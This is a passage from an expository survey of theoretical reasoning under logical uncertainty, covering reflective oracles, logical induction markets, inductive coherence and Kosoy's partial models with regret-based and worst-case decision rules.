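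The oracle's random answers block the diagonal argument. Let D be a program that queries the oracle about whether D itself prints a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle always returned yes, D would never print a 1, and if it always returned no, D would always print a 1, so the answer would be wrong in both cases.

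Now suppose the oracle says yes with probability r, so that D prints a 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, then D prints a 1 with probability above 1/2, and the rules require the oracle to say yes every time. If r is above 1/2, they require it to say no every time. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because D then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case.

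Reflective oracles also handle programs that may run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program T prints a 1 with probability 0.3, prints a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer every question about T as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number q between 0.3 and 0.5. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs and turns every semimeasure into a proper measure.

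The original proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point argument, much like the proof for the probability that describes itself. Given such an oracle, the class of all measures that come from programs with access to it contains its own dominant predictor, for the following reasons:

1. A program can list the whole class by listing all programs that may use the oracle. It does not have to remove any, because the oracle completes those that get stuck.
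2. A program with the oracle can calculate any listed program's predictions by repeatedly halving the range. If q is 0.4, the oracle says that q is not above 1/2, that it is above 1/4 and that it is above 3/8, and so on. If a question happens to hit q exactly, either answer leaves q at the edge of the remaining range.
3. The program can therefore calculate a mixture ξ of the whole class, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. It can also calculate the predictions of ξ, which are ratios of quantities it can approximate to any accuracy.
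4. A program with the oracle can print random bits with these probabilities. This program is on the list, so ξ belongs to the class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a more elaborate construction that covers weights a program can only approach from below, as in the Solomonoff mixture.

A program cannot defeat ξ by querying the oracle for the bit to which ξ gives the lower probability and printing that bit. The program is in the class, so the predictions of ξ must converge to the program's own probabilities. Whenever ξ gives a 1 any probability other than exactly 1/2, the program is certain to print the less likely bit, and ξ is off by more than 1/2. With probability 1 this can happen only finitely often. After the last time, ξ always predicts exactly 1/2, the oracle's answers are random,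 and the program's output is in effect a series of tosses of a nearly fair coin, which no method could predict much better than ξ does.

### Players who predict each other

The most direct use of reflective oracles is in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others use. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that class.

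Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and defect from then on, and that also defect forever once either player has defected. If a player is sure that the opponent uses a strategy in this class, the player's best response is also in the class.

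Larger classes run into Putnam's problem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants them to differ is like the program that prints the less likely bit. If both players used deterministic strategies and learned to predict each other perfectly, at least one would be playing badly.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class of all strategies computable with a shared reflective oracle solves the problem. The main step is showing that the class contains best responses. An agent that can only approximate expected utilities cannot always tell which of two options is better. With a reflective oracle, it can construct a program that prints a 1 with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/2, where a and b are the values of the two options on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is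 above 1/2 and takes the first option if the answer is yes. The oracle answers at random only if the options are equally good, in which case either choice is optimal.

In a known, computable repeated game, Bayesian players with a dominant prior over this class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although Bayesian theory does not require them to randomize. For players who do not know the game, Wyeth and colleagues instead prove convergence when each player regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts on it for a while. This forces the players to explore, which purely Bayesian players may consider too risky.

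John Nachbar's theorem, one of the earlier impossibility theorems that seem to conflict with these results, does not apply to the reflective class. It assumes, roughly, that for every randomizing strategy the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomizing strategy is reasonably likely to take. The reflective class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, consults the oracle about the tth program on the list and does the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the class disagrees with it in some round.

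Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem is harder to dismiss. They add a small random real number to each payoff, so that exact ties have probability 0 and rational players never randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class cannot include arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two options are exactly tied. The reply is valid, but it shows how much the result depends on exact ties, which real payoffs might not produce.

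### Learning part of a pattern

The Solomonoff mixture, which belongs to its own class, can fail to learn a regularity that covers only part of the data. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They used the mixture's own predictions to choose the odd bits, so that it repeatedly gives the correct even bit a probability clearly below 1. The usual guarantee does not apply, because no computable source produces the whole sequence. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1 removes the failure.

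Kusum proves that the dominant reflective predictor ξ learns such rules. The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis ν that uses ξ's predictions for the odd bits and assigns probability 1 to each even bit repeating the one before. A program with the oracle can calculate ξ's predictions, so ν is in the class and ξ(x) ≥ c ν(x) for some positive constant c. Both ξ(x) and ν(x) are products with one factor per bit. The factors for the odd bits cancel, and ν gives each correct even bit probability 1, so the probabilities ξ gave to the correct even bits have a product of at least c.

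If c is 2⁻²⁰, for example, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, and its probability for that bit must tend to 1. This holds whatever the odd bits are. The proof does not work for the Solomonoff mixture. Its predictions are only limit computable, so the matching ν may not belong to its class.

The method extends to rules that only give a range, such as "after a 1, another 1 has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The comparison hypothesis moves each prediction of ξ to the nearest point in the allowed range. Kusum shows that, for any data-producing process that obeys the rule, the predictions of ξ approach the allowed range with probability 1. If describing the rule takes 20 bits, including a constant that depends on ξ, then on average fewer than 700 predictions miss the range by more than 0.1. Partial models, which a later section describes, are hypotheses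 of this kind.

Lattimore and his co-authors asked whether the rescaled Solomonoff mixture can learn computable rules that give probabilities for selected bits. Kusum answers this for reflective predictors, but the question is still open for the rescaled mixture.

Kusum also has a result about calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If ξ keeps making predictions well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.8, then in the long run the suitably weighted share of 1s on those occasions also lies in that range. This holds for every sequence, even one designed to make ξ predict badly.

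### Agents that predict themselves

In the game results, each player has hypotheses about the others but treats its own strategy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents' hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions can then be evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, such an agent can infer that its copy will probably make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason.

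The grain of truth problem returns in a stricter form, since the class must contain universes in which the agent itself acts. The agent therefore needs a class that already contains the agents that use it to reason. Adding the agent's current strategy to the class is not enough, because the larger class changes the agent's predictions, the new predictions change its strategy, and the new strategy may again be missing from the class.

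Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide such a class, but they dislike how these oracles divide up the probability of programs that get stuck, because it adds arbitrary amounts to the mixture. Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, uses an oracle that answers questions only about ρ, a mixture over all programs that may consult this same oracle. Programs that get stuck contribute nothing to ρ. The drawbacks are that all agents must share one prior and that each agent may ask only a limited number of questions per action. An agent can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, while one with a reflective oracle can plan without limit.

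However, accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, any set of deterministic strategies can be stable for some choice of the agents' beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it was wrong.

### What the oracle costs

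No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could use it to calculate the predictions of ξ, and would therefore learn every computable pattern, as ξ does. Putnam's argument shows that no program can learn every computable pattern.

However, some reflective oracles are limit computable. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues proved it for larger alphabets. With such an oracle, ξ and the strategies in the game results are also limit computable.

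This does not contradict Sterkenburg's theorem that the limit computable predictors have no best member, because the reflective class contains only some limit computable predictors. A program with a halting oracle can calculate the predictions of ξ without random answers and print the less likely bit each time. The resulting sequence is limit computable but lies outside the class, and ξ never learns to predict it. So ξ is the best predictor among those that use its oracle, up to a fixed penalty for each predictor it is compared with, but it is not a universal learning machine.

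There are also many reflective oracles. Each gives a class that contains every computable measure, but the uncomputable members differ. For any measure, some reflective oracle makes it computable. An agent that wants to predict only itself and a computable environment can use any reflective oracle. Agents that want to predict one another must all use the same one, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming that they do. They suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

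## The case for beliefs that become coherent only in the limit

An agent with a reflective oracle can learn to predict other agents like itself, but no program can compute the oracle. Another compromise is to keep the agent computable and relax coherence. The agent uses the full language of arithmetic and can compute a probability for any sentence at any time, but its probabilities have to be coherent only in the limit.

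Demski's procedure for approximating his prior already produces beliefs that become coherent only in the limit. But convergence does not restrict the probabilities before the limit, which are the ones an agent would use. The later proposals add restrictions meant to give the agent sensible beliefs about a calculation before the agent finishes it.

### Earlier ways to relax coherence

A standard argument for coherence is that if an agent's probabilities break the probability laws, a bookie can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. In 1990 Ellery Eells objected that this standard is implausibly strong. An agent that gives probability 1/10 to a remote digit of π being a 7 will lose to any bookie who has calculated the digit, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

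In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed judging an agent's rationality by what the agent knows. A possibility stays open for an agent until the agent knows it is false, so losing bets to a bookie who knows an extra theorem is no sign of irrationality.

In 1983 Daniel Garber relaxed coherence to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein derived the shift from general relativity, physicists counted the shift as strong evidence for the theory. But an agent that is already certain of the shift cannot raise its probability for the theory by conditioning on the shift. Garber argued that physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. He required agents to know only the logical truths that a truth table can establish, and he assigned a probability to "the theory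 implies the shift" so that an agent could learn it like any other evidence.

Gaifman's 2004 proposal for agents with limited resources requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences. The agent's probabilities must respect the logical relations it can establish within that set, but they may violate relations whose proofs require sentences outside it.

All three proposals specify which logical relations an agent may overlook, but none requires the agent to notice a pattern among sentences it has not yet proved.

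### Inductive coherence

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) added a requirement of this kind. They considered a program that computes a probability Mₙ(φ) for every sentence φ at every stage n. Suppose φ is the claim that a certain slow program outputs 0, and ψ the claim that it outputs 1. Coherence in the limit allows Mₙ to give both claims probability 1 until the slow program finishes, even though a good reasoner would see much earlier that they cannot both be true.

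The requirement concerns sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, in the sense that the time it needs for the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. The sentences must be easy to write down, but their proofs can be as long as you like. Mₙ is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. The probability of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
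2. If each sentence φₙ in a quickly written sequence provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If three quickly written sequences are such that, for every n, PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1. PA need not settle which one it is.

Under these conditions, the program comes to believe the nth theorem in a quickly written sequence by about stage n, even if the proof would take far longer to find. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be the theorems, and let both ψₙ and χₙ be a contradiction. For every n, PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, so Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 by the first and third conditions. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats a single sentence forever is quickly written too.

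Garrabrant and colleagues satisfy the conditions with a version of Demski's method that draws random programs. At stage n, it uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, runs each encoded program for 2ⁿ steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. Mₙ(φ) is the exact probability that the method keeps the sentence φ. Calculating this by going through every combination of strings would take 2²⁵⁶ cases at stage 4, or about 10⁷⁷.

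Inductive coherence still doesn't give a distant digit of π a 1/10 chance of being a 7, because its three conditions concern what is provable and the 1/10 comes from a statistical regularity. Logical induction, which appeared in the same year, accounts for both provability and such regularities.

### A market in sentences

In logical induction, the agent's probabilities are prices. On day n, the agent publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the agent must buy and sell at that price. A price of $0.75 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

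Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction releases theorems. Let Dₙ be the finite set of sentences released by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters, so every theorem is eventually released. The agent's task is to get the prices right before the theorems are released.

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day n, it specifies some sentences and a formula for each. The formula takes the prices up to and including day n and gives the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its formulas for day n in polynomial time.

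The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price cannot cause a jump in the number of shares. Otherwise there might be no stable prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. But if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

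### What it means to exploit the market

Shares in many sentences are never settled, because PA neither proves nor refutes those sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares using worlds. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may contain contradictions that only a longer proof would reveal, and later releases eliminate such worlds.

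In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, minus what it owes on shares it has sold. The trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. Roughly, it risks a finite sum for unlimited possible gains.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has spent 4.50 dollars by day 9, which it would lose in a world where the sentence is false. Its net worth never falls below −4.50 dollars. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents for each day it has traded, and its gains grow without bound.

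A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite sum. This is a weakened ban on Dutch books, because the agent can still lose money to a bookie who has calculated the digit, and can lose a finite amount to any efficiently computable trader.

### A trader that punishes inconsistent prices

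Let φ be the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, and suppose a share of φ costs 60 cents and a share of its negation ¬φ costs 30. A trader can buy one of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth 1 dollar and the trader gains 10 cents without knowing anything about π. If the prices totaled 1.20 dollars, the trader would sell one share of each and gain 20 cents.

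The trader can make this strategy continuous by buying s shares of each, where s = 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ). The shares cost s(1 − s) and are worth s in every plausible world, so the trader makes s² that day and never loses money. At the first prices, s is 0.1 and the trader gains 1 cent. At the second, s is −0.2, so it sells a fifth of a share of each and gains 4 cents.

In a logical inductor the sum of these daily profits must therefore be finite. The two prices can add up to a total that is off from 1 dollar by 10 cents or more on only finitely many days, but the criterion doesn't limit the number of those days. A market whose total was off by 10 cents on each of its first million days would pay the trader 10,000 dollars and could still be a logical inductor.

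This trader needs no theorems, because plausible worlds obey the rules for "not" by definition. Suppose instead that exactly one of three sentences is true, but only a long proof shows this. If the prices add up to 1.10 dollars, a trader can sell one share of each and wait for the proof. Until then, some plausible worlds make all three sentences true, so the sale is risky. The trader keeps the risk finite by not selling again until the proof is found.

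### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any such process of deduction. Their algorithm simulates all the traders and chooses prices at which they can't win:

1. List the traders. Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program does not produce valid trading formulas for the day within its limit, it makes no trade. The list contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.
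2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If a trade might take it below −b, the copy scales the trade down.
3. Combine the copies into one trading firm. Trader k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the whole firm can never lose more than 2 dollars.
4. Find prices for day n at which the firm's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

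The fourth step starts with any set of prices for the sentences that the firm trades that day. It raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either does not trade a given sentence, buys it at 1 dollar, or sells it at 0, so it cannot make a profit.

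Suppose the firm consists of two traders. One is the trader from the last example, which buys 1 − p − q shares of both φ and ¬φ when their prices are p and q. The other buys 0.1 − p shares of φ, because about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. The adjustment leaves the prices unchanged only when p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. The second trader brings the price of φ to 0.1 and the first makes the price of ¬φ consistent with it, though neither could have set both prices alone.

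Repeating the adjustment does not always lead to a fixed point. With only the first trader, prices of 0.6 and 0.3 rise to 0.7 and 0.4, then fall back to 0.6 and 0.3, and so on forever. The algorithm instead tries fractions one after another until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point to satisfy step 4.

The firm's gains over all days are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, minus at most 2 dollars, so it would exploit the market too. This contradicts the limit on the firm's gains, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

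The deduction gives the algorithm only statements of the form "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and the algorithm never learns what the sentences mean. Each hypothesis in a Solomonoff mixture has to predict the data, but a trader can improve the prices by correcting one kind of inconsistency, even if it doesn't predict which sentences are true.

### Convergence, and belief ahead of proof

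The price of every sentence converges. Suppose a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market.

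The limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, with a certain gain of 10 cents on each. A similar argument shows that the limiting prices add up as probabilities should.

Demski's approximation has both properties. Logical induction adds a guarantee about timing. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share of φₙ whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, and repeat.

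For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Each particular case can be proved in PA by running the program to the end, which might take 2ⁿ days on input n. Yet the price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 dollar as n grows. So does the total price of the three separate claims, even if nobody can tell which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy, who could check only some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas but could come to trust the rest.

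The guarantee covers the long run of a sequence, not any particular sentence on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if every price on day 23 becomes 0. Its prices can therefore be badly wrong for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, so the objection to Demski's procedure partly applies to logical inductors too. But a market that only had to converge could keep making mistakes forever. On each day n, it could price the claim that the nth in a series of remote digits of π is a 7 at 99 cents, and correct the price only once the digit is known. The logical induction criterion rules this out, because a trader could sell those claims and profit without limit.

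### Calibration and the digits of pi

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely are true. Suppose a sequence of sentences can be generated quickly, and PA can prove or disprove each one. If infinitely many of them are priced between 79 and 81 cents on day n, where n is the sentence's position in the sequence, and the share of those that are true converges, it converges to a value between 79% and 81%.

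The condition that the share settles down is necessary. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true if a different very remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't calculate these digits should give every sentence probability 1/2. But if the group of a billion is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next group is false, the share falls to 10% or less. For such sequences the theorem only guarantees that the share keeps returning to the right range or arbitrarily close to it. For any selection in which a quick program can find out how each case turned out before the next prediction is due, there is a stronger guarantee that the average error tends to 0.

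Logical inductors also give the sensible 1/10 for a digit of π. Suppose the nth claim says that a particular digit is a 7, and that the digit is so remote that nobody could calculate it by day n. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which the long-run share of 7s differs from 10%. Then the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times and would receive, on average, 10 cents for every 8 it spent. The result depends on the digits being hard to predict. If there were a quick way to predict them, some trader would use it, and its trades would move the prices toward its predictions.

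The objection to Hacking's fix was that it gave the agent no guidance about a sentence before its proof. The criterion answers this by providing such guidance, but the guidance takes effect only after some unknown number of days.

### Sentences that PA leaves open

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if PA does not refute it, and below 1 if PA does not prove it. To see why, suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence φ fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 1/2, another when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. It would spend at most 1 dollar in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since there is always a plausible world in which φ is true, the trader's possible gains would also have no limit, even if PA never proves φ.

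The limiting price of an unrefuted sentence φ also has a lower bound of C × 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. The limiting prices also give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many. For sentences about a stream of data bits, the limiting prices dominate the Solomonoff mixture, but the mixture does not dominate them, for the same reason as with the modified Demski prior.

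An agent can therefore treat a logical inductor as a prior and condition it on new axioms. The conditional prices, Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), form a logical inductor for PA with ψ added. Early on, this ratio can exceed 100%, so the definition caps it there. For example, if φ ∧ ψ costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200%.

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor's price for the sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "no proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. The inductor learns to expect that no search will find a contradiction in PA, but it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. It therefore cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition, which would require that certainty.

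### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor's prices are computable, so the language of arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor has beliefs about its own beliefs. Its estimates of its current prices become accurate over time. For any sequence of sentences that can be generated quickly, the gap between today's price and today's expectation of the price on a chosen later day tends to 0. If the expected later price kept exceeding the current price, a trader could exploit the market by buying now and selling later.

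Another theorem describes self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor gives φ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

The theorem has to allow for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be true exactly when its own price on a certain later day is below 50 cents. If the agent supposes that the later price will be 50 cents or more, then φ is false, and the agent should expect its later self to be wrong. The theorem therefore replaces the condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the price passes p. The agent then trusts its later beliefs except where the answer depends on an exact threshold in one of its own prices.

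### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. A program can still compute each day's prices as exact fractions, but it cannot give a day by which a price will be within a chosen margin, such as 0.01, of its limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. If a program could, we could find out whether a sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin, and a day later than the one the program computed for it, on which φ's price is still below 1 by at least that margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. We could then decide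 which sentences are theorems of PA, which no program can do.

The limiting prices are therefore limit computable, like Demski's prior. On any single day, the prices are far from coherent. The algorithm gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences at a time, so infinitely many theorems have a price of 0 every day.

### Drawbacks

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. They give no figure for its running time, which they call underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries fractions. The running time is clearly enormous, since the search as written tests each candidate set of prices against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences traded that day. With 100 sentences, each candidate has to be tested against about 10³⁰ assignments, and the number of candidates has no simple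 bound. A stricter limit on the traders, such as n² steps, would make the algorithm faster, but it would miss patterns that slower traders could find.

The guarantees are asymptotic, and the proof about convergence shows that for some of them no algorithm can provide a general deadline. This matters most for an agent that faces a question only once. Levine discusses programs that can read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Levine suggests that logical induction could give this program a degree of confidence while it is still looking for a proof. Over an endless series of opponents, its confidence would come to reflect any pattern that a quick program could find, but there is no guarantee about its confidence for a single opponent on a given day.

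A logical inductor's traders also determine which sentences get attention, and the algorithm has no way to concentrate on a question whose answer an agent needs before it acts. It is also hard to see why a particular price changed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

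It is less clear how well logical inductors handle questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false can sensibly answer that some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. A logical inductor can condition on the false statement, but as the statement's price falls to 0, the result becomes a ratio of two numbers approaching 0. An agent that is a program needs answers to such questions when it considers an action that its own code will not choose. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how far their approach meets this need and whether it solves Garber's puzzle about old evidence.

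## The case for partial models without logic

Logical inductors can express any statement of arithmetic, but their algorithm is impractical and some of their guarantees hold only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, thinks agents can do without the logical language. In a 2019 exchange with Demski, she credited logical induction with helping to move her away from pure Bayesianism and towards partial models, which describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open, but she didn't think logic was the important part. She proposes to judge agents by provable bounds on the reward they lose, and to require algorithms fast enough to run.

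### Judging an agent by its regret

Kosoy prefers to start from what an agent should achieve, since researchers can only speculate about what happens inside an intelligent agent. Her usual standard is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 dollar with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Someone who knew would win an average of 700 dollars in 1,000 plays. If the agent would win an average of 660 dollars, its regret is 40 dollars.

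A regret bound is a theorem that limits this loss for every environment in some class. If the bound grows more slowly than the number of plays, the average loss per play tends to 0. The standard does not measure beliefs, so good predictions count only if they help the agent earn reward.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, notes that AIXI does as well as possible on average over its own prior, but need not do well in any particular environment. No agent has a useful regret bound for all computable environments, because some contain traps, which are irreversible changes. For example, in one environment action A might lead to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever, while in another the rewards are swapped. The agent can only find out which environment it is in by making the irreversible choice, so in at least one of them its regret grows linearly with time.

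Even in simple environments without traps, an agent's regret can grow exponentially with the length of the environment's description. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a secret 40-bit password, and can try as often as it likes. The password adds only about 40 bits to the description, but finding it takes about 550 billion attempts on average.

Computation restricts the class further. Limiting the running time of the programs in AIXI's mixture typically gives a computable agent that is still far too slow. Efficient methods exist for environments with few states, but those environments are much simpler than the real world. An agent that compares complete models usually has to be able to simulate each of them, so the models have to be simpler than the agent. The real world isn't simpler than the agent, if only because it contains other agents. Reflective oracles avoid this problem,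 but Kosoy objects that sharing one amounts to designing all the agents centrally.

### Models that leave part of the world open

Formally, a partial model is a set of probability distributions. The set should be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The model is true if the actual distribution belongs to the set. A complete model is a partial model with only one distribution.

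*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced the idea with a kind of sequence that the Solomonoff mixture can fail to predict, in which every second bit repeats the one before. The corresponding partial model contains every distribution that makes these repetitions certain, whatever probabilities it assigns to the other bits. This model is short to describe, and it remains true even if the other bits depend on the weather or on a computation too large for the agent to simulate.

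Partial models can also restrict probabilities. Suppose a sensor shows 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it shows one of these at random instead of the true reading. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all distributions with this property is a partial model of the sensor that contains no theory of what it measures.

Kosoy proved that for any countable list of partial models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the environment satisfies. The environment's other features can be arbitrarily complicated, and can even depend on the forecasts in a way designed to make the forecasts fail.

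The proof adapts the market of logical induction so that gamblers bet on future observations instead of sentences. Each partial model has its own gamblers, who choose bets that are profitable if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, that model's gamblers would make unlimited profits, which the market prevents.

This theorem shows that an agent can learn part of a pattern without a logical language, but not that it can do so quickly, because Kosoy left computational complexity aside and the proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Kusum's later results on similar regularities rely on an uncomputable reflective oracle. In the 2019 exchange, Kosoy doubted how much this forecasting method mattered, since an agent that wants reward can use partial models more directly.

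### Choosing the best worst case

An agent with a partial model cannot calculate a single expected reward for each action, because the expected reward differs across the distributions in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a cautious rule from earlier work on decision theory. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this value is highest.

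Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 are red and the rest are black. The agent can take 45 dollars, or draw a ball and win 100 dollars if it is red.

| Action | Expected reward with 40 red balls | Expected reward with 60 red balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payment | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Draw a ball | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The agent takes the payment, but it would draw a ball if the payment were only 35 dollars. A Bayesian who thought red and black equally likely would value the draw at 50 dollars and choose to draw in both cases.

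Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that people often behave like the cautious agent. They usually value a bet on red less when the urn's mix of colours is unknown than when the urn is known to be half red, and the same goes for bets on black. No single probability for red explains this, because the values of the two bets on the unknown urn would then have to add up to 100 dollars. With the partial model above, each of these two bets is worth 40 dollars.

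A drawback of the rule is that two bets together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that considered the bets one at a time would refuse to pay 45 dollars for either the bet on red or the bet on black. Yet buying both costs 90 dollars and returns 100 whatever happens. The agent has to evaluate the two purchases as one plan to recognize this guaranteed profit.

The agent can also gain by choosing at random. If it can have either bet for free but not both, picking one outright guarantees an expected 40 dollars, while picking by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected 50, whatever the mix. A Bayesian never gains by randomizing this way.

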